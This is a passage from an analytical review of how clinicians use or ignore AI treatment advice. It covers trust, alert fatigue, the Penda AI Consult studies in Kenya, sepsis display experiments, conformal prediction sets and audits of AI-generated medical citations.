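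Psychologists at a Danish online therapy clinic set conditions for trusting an AI model from the start. Kelly (2025) interviewed them for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* while they tried the model on fictional patients. The model used questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatment programmes suited each patient: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia. The psychologists first worked out what the output meant, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided when they would rely on it.

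The clinicians were willing to use the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before the clinical interview, if something else flagged suicide risk. They liked seeing how uncertain each prediction was and which answers counted for and against it. They also wanted ongoing data on the model's performance. This seems the most useful of their requests, because an explanation can sound right when the prediction is wrong.

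However, clinicians' reported trust is a weak guide to what they will do. In the nurse-dominant pilot described earlier, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Most research still relies on such reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking people about it.

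Limited time is also a large part of why clinicians use or ignore advice. Penda's clinicians asked for a short summary in 61% of their requests and a comprehensive consultation in 15%. In the United States, clinicians who saw an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message started from it only 19.4% of the time, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Using the draft cut the median response time from 355 seconds to 331, but the time spent reading drafts often cancelled out the saving. These drafts were messages rather than treatment recommendations, but treatment advice also takes time to read.

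Timing can also make advice awkward to accept. When Penda redesigned AI Consult to run automatically, it first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing them. Some clinicians wrote their notes even later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

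### The threat of a lawsuit

A doctor who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors would react, according to the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). They gave mock juries simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a CT scan. One patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed, and the other died of lung cancer. The researchers compared jurors' reactions when an AI had agreed with the radiologist and when it had flagged the problem.

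When the AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim doesn't give those percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made errors.

For diagnosis, this pushes doctors towards the AI whenever it flags something. A radiologist who dismisses a flag as false gets no legal reward for being right and, if wrong, may face a jury that knows the AI flagged the tumour. Ordering another scan costs money and worries the patient but is much less likely to end in a lawsuit. Bernstein fears more of this defensive medicine.

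The effect on treatment decisions is harder to predict. The mock cases were about missed findings on scans, and the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. A doctor who prescribes a harmful drug because an AI recommended it could also face a lawsuit, and blaming the software might not help much. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. A doctor who fears being sued either for rejecting AI advice or for following it has good reason to check it. Bernstein's group has found that double-checking AI results could reduce the malpractice risk, but busy doctors may not have time for it.

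Mock juries show how jurors might decide, but it is unclear whether doctors change their behaviour in response. The profession is worried about liability, and in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from it when AI products harm patients.

### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

Hospitals had trouble with ignored advice long before language models. Doctors override most drug alerts from prescribing software, and many of those overrides are justified. A typical alert responds to a pair of drugs and takes little account of the patient. It will warn that an antibiotic can strengthen the effect of warfarin even if the doctor has already booked extra blood tests for that reason. It may repeat the warning at the next prescription, when the doctor and patient already know about the risk.

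An override rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't measure whether doctors made the right decisions. Suppose software shows 100 alerts and only five of them should change the prescription. A doctor who reads them all and acts on those five has an override rate of 95%, and so does a doctor who dismisses 95 at random. On average, the second doctor will miss almost all of the alerts that mattered.

The bigger danger is that doctors who see enough pointless warnings gradually start dismissing them without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. AI doesn't solve this by itself. Strong and colleagues found studies in which frequent false alarms from AI tools gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work.

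Penda ran into the problem while testing the automatic version of AI Consult. At first the tool raised serious alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda made the tool more lenient. In another early fault, acknowledging one alert could trigger the next, which left clinicians stuck in a loop of pop-ups.

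Some poor alerts remained in routine use. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when it was recorded in the notes that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said that it flagged the treatment as incomplete when the patient needed a single immediate dose. Both clinicians seem to have been right to override the alerts.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

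Three studies measured care at Penda as the tool changed. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to click the button. Korom and colleagues studied the automatic version from January to April 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of the automatic version from April to July 2025. Wang and colleagues cite this trial as a model for testing their lung cancer system in practice.

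The automatic version checks the notes each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern. In Korom and colleagues' study, the clinician had to acknowledge the red alert before continuing, but could then keep or change the plan. All three studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

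| | Record review, 2024 | Rollout, early 2025 | Randomised trial, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,469, all with AI | 20,589 with AI, 18,990 without | 4,693 with AI, 4,654 without |
| How the advice appeared | On request | Automatically, by colour | Automatically, by colour |
| How often clinicians acted on it | Changed their notes in 38% of visits | Visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% | Followed 19.5% of red alerts fully and 57.3% partly |
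| Treatment | No comparison group | 12.7% fewer errors | Better odds of an appropriate plan (odds ratio 1.71) |
| Patient outcomes | No harm from AI advice found | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The record review came closest to the strict measure of uncritical acceptance, because the researchers could compare a clinician's notes before and after the advice. Trained Kenyan physicians read both versions and judged that 99% of the AI's responses mostly or fully followed local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. In 79% of the visits where clinicians did make changes, the changes included the treatment plan.

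The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42 (58% in total). They acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance, which is alarming if true.

The difference in how often clinicians followed helpful and harmful advice may be partly an artefact of the counting. A clinician had to change something in the notes to act on helpful advice, but harmful advice could match the final notes without any change, because the AI sometimes endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions of this sort, such as approving a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. A clinician who then left the plan alone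 would probably count as having followed the AI. The AI still failed those patients by missing a mistake it could have caught, but it didn't lead the clinician to abandon a correct decision. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 cases.

In the early 2025 rollout, Penda gave the automatic version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. They barely responded in the first month, when around 35–40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound, so it started a campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers praised those who used the tool well, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw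 the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. During the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. After the campaign began, they made 12.7% fewer (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Based on these figures, about 57% of visits had a treatment error without the tool and 49% with it. Penda had also fixed slow responses during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

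The campaign rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, which is a concern because it may encourage uncritical acceptance. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no red alerts unresolved, which is desirable only if the alerts were always right. The physician panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so the clinician's plan may have been fine in roughly a third of them. The panel also found errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, so a clinician who treats green as proof of a good plan will miss many errors. Neither figure is exact, because the panel's members agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

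There was no clear benefit in how patients felt after the rollout. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits took longer when clinicians had the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

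The randomised trial was a harder test, partly because clinicians received no extra incentives for following the advice. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the group without it.

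After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw percentages showed the opposite, plausibly because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The trial leaves uncertain whether the tool prevents a few failures. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, and an effect that large seems unlikely given the results.

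Expert physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI. Yet the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. This is possibly because the experts were reading the clinicians' notes, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them. In the rollout, too, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Better note-writing, rather than better treatment, may therefore explain some of the improvement in both studies.

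It is also possible that treatment improved but the outcome measures didn't detect it. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and patients don't always notice bad prescribing. In the rollout, those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes in patients.

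### Which mistake is more common?

At Penda, clinicians ignored correct advice more than five times as often as they followed wrong advice. In the 1,469 visits from 2024, they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance 362 times. Harmful advice appeared in their final notes 67 times, and the AI may not have caused all of those cases.

The trial supports the same conclusion. Its expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, neutral in 4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4% (42 alerts). The panel also judged whether each clinician had been justified in following or not following the advice, and found 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 42 of the 716 can have involved unsafe or inappropriate advice, so nearly all of the rest must be cases in which a clinician disregarded some or all of a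 reasonable recommendation.

The laboratory studies gave a different impression mainly because their tools were wrong so often. The nurses and physicians in the pilot study accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, which is close to Penda's 58%, but the pilot's tool was wrong in more than half of its cases, while Penda's gave harmful advice in 8%. The two groups differed more in how they handled good advice, since the pilot's participants accepted 84% of right recommendations and Penda's clinicians did not act on most of the useful ones. Participants in an experiment have to respond to each recommendation, whereas clinicians in routine care can close the window and move on to the next patient.

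These counts don't reflect how much harm each mistake does. The rollout included two deaths that reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but early in the rollout red alerts didn't always display, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Even when an alert did display and was left unresolved, the clinician may have missed it, not read it, or read it and disagreed. The software records all three in the same way, although only the last is a considered rejection.

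All of this evidence comes from one well-organised private network, where clinical officers often work without a senior colleague to ask. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a researcher who cautions that the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Specialists there might ignore more of the advice, or have better reasons for ignoring it.

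Penda showed that a health system can get clinicians to act on more alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case where the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they did not report whether the coached clinicians also became more likely to follow incorrect alerts.

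## Does showing alternatives make clinicians more critical?

Showing alternatives probably doesn't make clinicians more critical by itself. Clinicians are more likely to consider a treatment when it appears on the screen, whether it is good or poor. Two sepsis studies by overlapping research teams provide most of the limited direct evidence on treatment decisions. Both compared a single recommendation with several options. In the larger study, physicians who saw two or three options did about as well as physicians without AI.

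### Why a second option might help

A single answer can anchor a clinician's judgment, meaning that the clinician starts from it and only adjusts it. For example, the 87-year-old woman's swollen feet probably came from her heart drug, diltiazem. A doctor who reads only "increase the furosemide" can accept it without a reason to prefer it, and will probably think about how much to give. If the screen also offers "stop the diltiazem", the doctor needs a reason to choose one over the other, and may discover the side effect when working out why anyone would stop the drug.

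Showing only the top treatment also makes a near-tie look like a firm recommendation. While building an interface for a sepsis model, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, noticed that the model often gave several treatments similar scores.

There is some evidence that mentioning an option gets clinicians to consider it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians talked through complex sepsis cases. One patient had received a lot of fluid and his breathing was getting worse. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered a diuretic to remove fluid. Of the 19 whose screens mentioned diuretics, 12 considered them and nine of those 12 gave them. A mention could have this effect whatever the screen reported about the treatment, so a bad option could presumably get the same attention.

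In an influential older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, doctors were less likely to change an existing plan when they had two alternatives (28%) than when they had one (47%). Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite in a study of 402 American physicians that did not involve AI. In one scenario, the physician was about to renew a prescription for the opioid oxycodone when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert listed one drug, 30.5% of physicians switched, compared with 56.4% when it listed two or more.

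Random choice could explain some of that increase, because it would lead physicians to switch from the existing plan half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. But with four alternatives it would have produced 80% switching, and the actual figure was 55%. The bigger problem for our question is that every drug on the list was appropriate. Altinger and colleagues also chose drugs with similar risks and benefits, which left physicians with little to compare. Physicians may see three similar drugs on a list as a stronger hint to stop the opioid.

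### Four ways to show alternatives

The simplest way to show alternatives is a ranked list, as in the antidepressant experiment described earlier. Clinicians' scores in that experiment fell when the top drug was a bad one, even though reasonable drugs were listed just below it. No clinician saw only one drug, so the list may have prevented some mistakes, but it didn't prevent all of them.

A ranked list has an arbitrary length, whereas a conformal prediction set includes as many options as needed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set with two diseases, B and D, at 95% confidence.

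To build such a set, developers can take past cases with known answers that the model has not trained on and look up the probability it gave to the right answer in each. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, they use the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 10%, the set for a new patient includes every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives B 60%, D 25% and two other diseases 8% and 7%, the clinician sees B and D. A target of 99% would require a lower cutoff and would usually produce a longer list.

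The 95% is an average over many patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the past ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the method remains valuable when there are enough past cases. With only 99 past cases, the true figure could easily be 92% or 98%, depending on which cases the developers happened to use.

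A set can also meet its target and still be awkward to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) tested three versions of conformal prediction for classifying abnormal cervical cells. The sets reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), theory doesn't establish how a person should best choose from a set.

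A more basic difficulty is that calibrating a set requires cases with known right answers, which treatment decisions rarely have. If developers used what earlier doctors prescribed instead, the 95% would be the chance that the set contains what a doctor would have prescribed, even when that prescription was a mistake.

A third display gives arguments for and against each option. It is a form of evaluative AI, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes as encouraging people to consider the evidence for themselves. But the arguments could persuade clinicians instead of helping them check the options. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a simulation of clinical decision support whose participants included clinicians, written explanations led to severe overreliance. Arguments on both sides might offset this, but a model could also write a more convincing case for the option it recommends.

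One experiment outside medicine came close to testing this question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's choice with explanations of why that choice was better than an alternative. Participants followed wrong advice about as often with either kind of explanation, even when they had made their own decision first. When both options were poor, they tended to choose the better of the two.

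The fourth display contrasts the AI's suggestion with standard care. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* after consulting 14 primary care providers about choosing antidepressants. One of the early sketches the providers discussed marked drugs as favourable or unfavourable for a particular patient and gave a reason, such as the patient's anxiety for favouring mirtazapine. Appointments in American primary care last about 20 minutes on average, and the providers didn't want to decide whether to trust the tool every time they used it. They also wanted to go through the options and side effects with the patient, who might have views about both.

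Jacobs and colleagues therefore suggested explanations that appear only on request and address the differences between the AI's advice and current standards. This seems sensible for busy doctors, since a departure from the guideline is a good place to start checking. But clinicians must know when they need an explanation, which is also a weakness of the AI Consult button in Kenya. Doctors may also fail to check the AI's advice against a trusted source shown beside it. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) found automation bias among physicians choosing treatments with both an AI and an established source of evidence.

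### How intensive care clinicians used a chart of alternatives

The 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues was an early comparison of displays for a treatment decision. Twenty-four clinicians from one American hospital system used the records of four real sepsis patients to decide on fluids and vasopressors, thinking aloud as they did so. The AI was a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had usually done for similar patients.

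Each clinician saw four versions of the screen in the same order:

1. No AI.
2. A recommendation in text.
3. The recommendation with a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient.
4. The recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often doctors had given each one to similar patients.

The chart of alternatives had no visible effect on agreement with the AI. Clinicians made the same choice as the model about 42% of the time with every version that included a recommendation, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen one. They found the AI clearly more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone, but the chart of alternatives had no statistically clear advantage over text. They also rated cases with the alternatives about one point harder, on a seven-point scale, than cases without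 AI. Perhaps they were thinking harder or found the chart confusing. The chart of alternatives always came last, so the order may also have contributed.

The clinicians' think-aloud comments were more informative. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two followed at least part of every one. The other 12 did what the researchers called negotiation, adopting part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, they followed the advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not both. One had no objection to the recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient didn't respond within a couple of hours.

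Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest to appropriate reliance when nobody knows the right answer, and they thought the chart of alternatives might support it. That is plausible, because a clinician has to look at the parts of a recommendation to separate them. But a clinician could also choose something between their own plan and the AI's without checking either part. The study had no correct answers to compare decisions against, so we can't tell from it whether negotiated decisions were better than the others.

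Some clinicians used the chart with little checking. One dropped a plan to restart vasopressors partly because few doctors had done so for similar patients. Another, on learning that a higher score meant better outcomes, replied, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." Several colleagues distrusted the information about other doctors' choices and worried that it would lead novices to copy common mistakes.

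### One recommendation or several?

The later sepsis experiment had many more participants, and an expert panel had scored treatments for each case. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to one of three displays, all based on the same model. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. A decision counted as optimal if the panel had given that treatment its top score for the case.

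| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with the single recommendation, although the researchers had expected the lists to protect them from bad advice by leaving them more room to reason. The difference between the single recommendation and the list of options to avoid was statistically significant, but its advantages over the list of options to consider and over no AI could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that alternatives are better than a single answer, though it doesn't prove they are worse.

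When the listed options to consider were bad, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, while physicians without AI chose those same treatments only 1.8% of the time. When the model wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The single recommendation also drew physicians towards bad treatments. They chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians who didn't follow the advice exactly made up for this. When it was poor, many of them picked a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor decision, and these treatments were often optimal. In the case of a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, the share of physicians who would add a vasopressor only if fluid failed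 rose by 24 percentage points. The model could not have recommended that plan, because none of its twelve treatments had a condition attached.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, and that seeing only one recommendation left them more attention for this. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One physician complained about being given options to consider: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

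I would not build a safeguard on this explanation yet. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases in which the best treatment was often one step from a bad recommendation. If the best treatment had been further away, moving towards the recommendation might have made decisions worse.

### Plans with conditions attached

Adding a vasopressor only if fluid fails is a simple conditional plan. The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested gives all its advice as conditional plans. It lists a main treatment and its alternatives, the conditions doctors must confirm before starting each one, and what to do if a condition is not met or remains unclear.

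One of its cases was a 68-year-old whose cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. The patient also had scarring lung disease and needed continuous oxygen, so radiotherapy might control the tumour but permanently damage the lungs. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as a possibility, and gave low-burden palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. It advised doctors to go ahead with local treatment if a biopsy, scans and lung assessments supported it, to move to the fallback if the tests ruled it out, and to keep to the more cautious plan and reassess if doubt remained.

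This format puts the assumptions behind a recommendation on the page, which makes them easier to check. Physicians who used the system wrote fuller plans. They improved most at listing possible treatments and the conditions for each, scoring about 21 points higher than physicians working alone and nine points higher than those with a searchable reference. But the system writes out both the treatments and their conditions, so physicians could have improved their scores by copying them.

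Wang and colleagues did not measure reliance, so their study doesn't show how often physicians followed wrong suggestions or rejected right ones. The experiment also had no group that saw a single plan from the same system, so it can't separate the benefit of showing alternatives from the benefit of a knowledgeable AI.

### When a list beats a single answer

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but the clinician still has to pick it. Suppose an AI's single answer is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its list of three contains the right answer in 95. A clinician who always follows the single answer makes 80 right decisions. A clinician who uses the list, and picks the right answer in a share *q* of those 95 cases, makes 95 × *q*. The list therefore leads to more right decisions only if *q* is more than 80/95, or about 84%.

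In 80 of the 100 cases, the top option is right and the other two can only distract. In another 15, one of the other two is right, so the list can help. If clinicians are distracted into a wrong choice in eight of the 80, they have to find the right answer in eight of the 15 just to break even. In the last five cases, the right answer isn't on the list, and a clinician who looks only at the list will be wrong.

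The target is lower for clinicians who reject good advice when shown a single answer. Those who make only 70 right decisions that way would do better with a list if they picked correctly from it 74% of the time. This matters because the clinicians in Kenya ignored a lot of good advice.

No treatment study has directly measured *q* in the way this calculation needs, and the nearest results from diagnosis are not encouraging. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), ten physicians correctly judged whether to trust the AI's diagnostic help in 61.5% of cases. Their own diagnosis was right in 54.5% of the cases they judged correctly and 20.8% of the rest. Some results look better but count only whether the right diagnosis was on the physician's list, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment usually has to commit to one plan.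 In the *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* trial, for example, AI help raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, but physicians could name three diagnoses and were counted as right if any of them was correct.

Lists also take time to read, and irrelevant options waste some of that time. One physician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* asked why the screen showed treatments that no reasonable doctor would choose. In the larger sepsis experiment, eight physicians commented that the AI added to their burden, and all eight had seen one of the lists. A plausible wrong option is worse than an absurd one, because the clinician has to investigate it and may choose it.

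The alternatives also usually come from the same model as the first answer and may share its mistake. In the sepsis experiment, clinicians who always chose from the options to consider would have made the optimal decision no more often than those who always followed the single recommendation. For the woman with swollen feet, a model that missed diltiazem as the cause might offer more furosemide, a second diuretic and compression stockings. Her doctor could compare all three carefully and still leave her on diltiazem.

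## Does citing evidence make clinicians more critical?

A citation helps a clinician catch a wrong recommendation only if the clinician opens the source and the source reveals the error. If the clinician doesn't open it, the citation makes the advice look better supported. Researchers know a good deal about how often AI citations are faulty but much less about what clinicians do with them, so it is hard to say which effect is larger for treatment decisions.

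### Why doctors ask for sources

When doctors disagree about a treatment, they often look for studies. Qian Yang of Cornell University and colleagues designed a decision support tool around this habit in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*, they first interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians and learned that doctors who disagree weigh each study by its quality and by how closely it fits the patient.

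Yang's prototype showed the patient's history and test results beside the AI's suggestion, followed by relevant studies with a short summary of each. GPT-3, an early large language model, found and summarised the studies. Yang told Healio's *Q&A* (2023) that the team made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care.

Yang's team wanted the cited studies to help doctors rely on the AI appropriately. Doctors found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to explanations of how the algorithm worked. Many also wanted to know whether anyone had validated the tool in clinical trials, which developers seldom do. But the team interviewed doctors about their views of a prototype and did not report how many errors the studies helped them catch. A doctor who read only the summaries would also have been using one AI's summary of the literature to check another AI's suggestion.

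Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this is weaker evidence that checking lowers trust, because participants chose whether to check and sceptical people may check more.

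The experiment used general question answering, and citations may sway doctors less. Still, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar results, in which more citations made an answer seem more credible whether or not they supported it.

### What has to happen for a citation to stop an error

A citation can fail in several places. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions that a list of references tends to blur: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. For a citation to stop a wrong treatment, the clinician also has to do something with it. All of the following must happen:

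1. The source exists.
2. It bears on this patient.
3. The error shows in it, so a careful reader could see that the recommendation doesn't follow.
4. The clinician opens it.
5. The clinician recognises the conflict.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI makes 100 wrong recommendations and cites a real, relevant source for each. The error is visible in half of the sources. Clinicians open 20 of the 100 sources, 10 of which show the error, and they notice it 70% of the time. They therefore catch 7 of the wrong recommendations through the citations. If they opened every source, they would catch 35. Even if they also noticed every visible error, they would catch only 50, because the other 50 sources don't show the error.

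The calculation assumes that clinicians open sources regardless of what is in them. They will catch more than seven if they mostly open a source when the advice looks odd, and fewer if they mostly do so on unfamiliar topics, where a conflict is harder to recognise.

Even a small boost to credibility could cancel this benefit. Suppose that clinicians reject 50 of 100 wrong recommendations when there are no citations, about the same share as in the nurse-dominant pilot. With citations, they catch seven errors by reading the sources. To reach 50 again, they must reject 43 of the remaining 93, or 46%, on their own judgment. If the citations make those 93 so convincing that clinicians reject fewer than 46% of them, clinicians will follow more wrong advice than before. Because that is a drop of only four percentage points, it matters how many of the sources are good and how many clinicians open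 them.

### Do the sources exist, and do they support the claims?

Language models often invent references when they write them from memory. *Med-V1* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered medical questions and cited papers in several formats. When the models had to give DOIs, the permanent codes that identify papers online, most were invalid. Both models produced more supported claims when they gave ordinary references with authors and titles.

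Invented references have also entered the medical literature. Columbia University researchers found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about one in 24,000, but the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025.

The easiest citation check for software is whether the source exists, but it is also the least informative. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited the citations three models gave while working on unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the cited sources existed, although GLM-5.1 invented some clinical trial registration numbers. An AI judge then compared each real source with the claim it was supposed to support.

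| Model | Real citations | Source fully supports the claim | Source partly supports it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |

The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text of some papers. A second AI judge gave different percentages for wrong papers but also ranked GLM-5.1 worst. Unanswered questions are also harder to find sources for than most treatment questions.

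The best-known audit of AI citations for ordinary medical questions is SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether the web pages that language models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it found that at least half of a model's responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that models that searched for sources before answering also had this problem.

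These figures count whole responses, so they look worse than a count of single claims would. A response fails if any one of its statements lacks full support. If each response has ten statements, and each statement has a 93% chance of full support, only about half of the responses will pass (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). A doctor who needs only one of those statements would still have a 93% chance that it is fully supported.

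Zhang and colleagues assessed individual claims, using a task that was easier than it would be in practice. They had a model write 222 clinical questions that could be answered from four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease prevention. They gave 14 models the same relevant sections and told them to attach a short, exact quote to every clinical claim, so a doctor could check it without opening the source. Software tested whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and an AI judge decided whether it supported every part of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and mostly agreed with the judge.

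| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims that the quote fully supports | Claims that the quote or the sections provided fully support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

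Most models could copy a sentence accurately but had more trouble choosing one that covered the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The guideline sentence it quoted included the drug, dose and purpose but not the 12 weeks, so a doctor checking the start date would have had to go back to the guideline.

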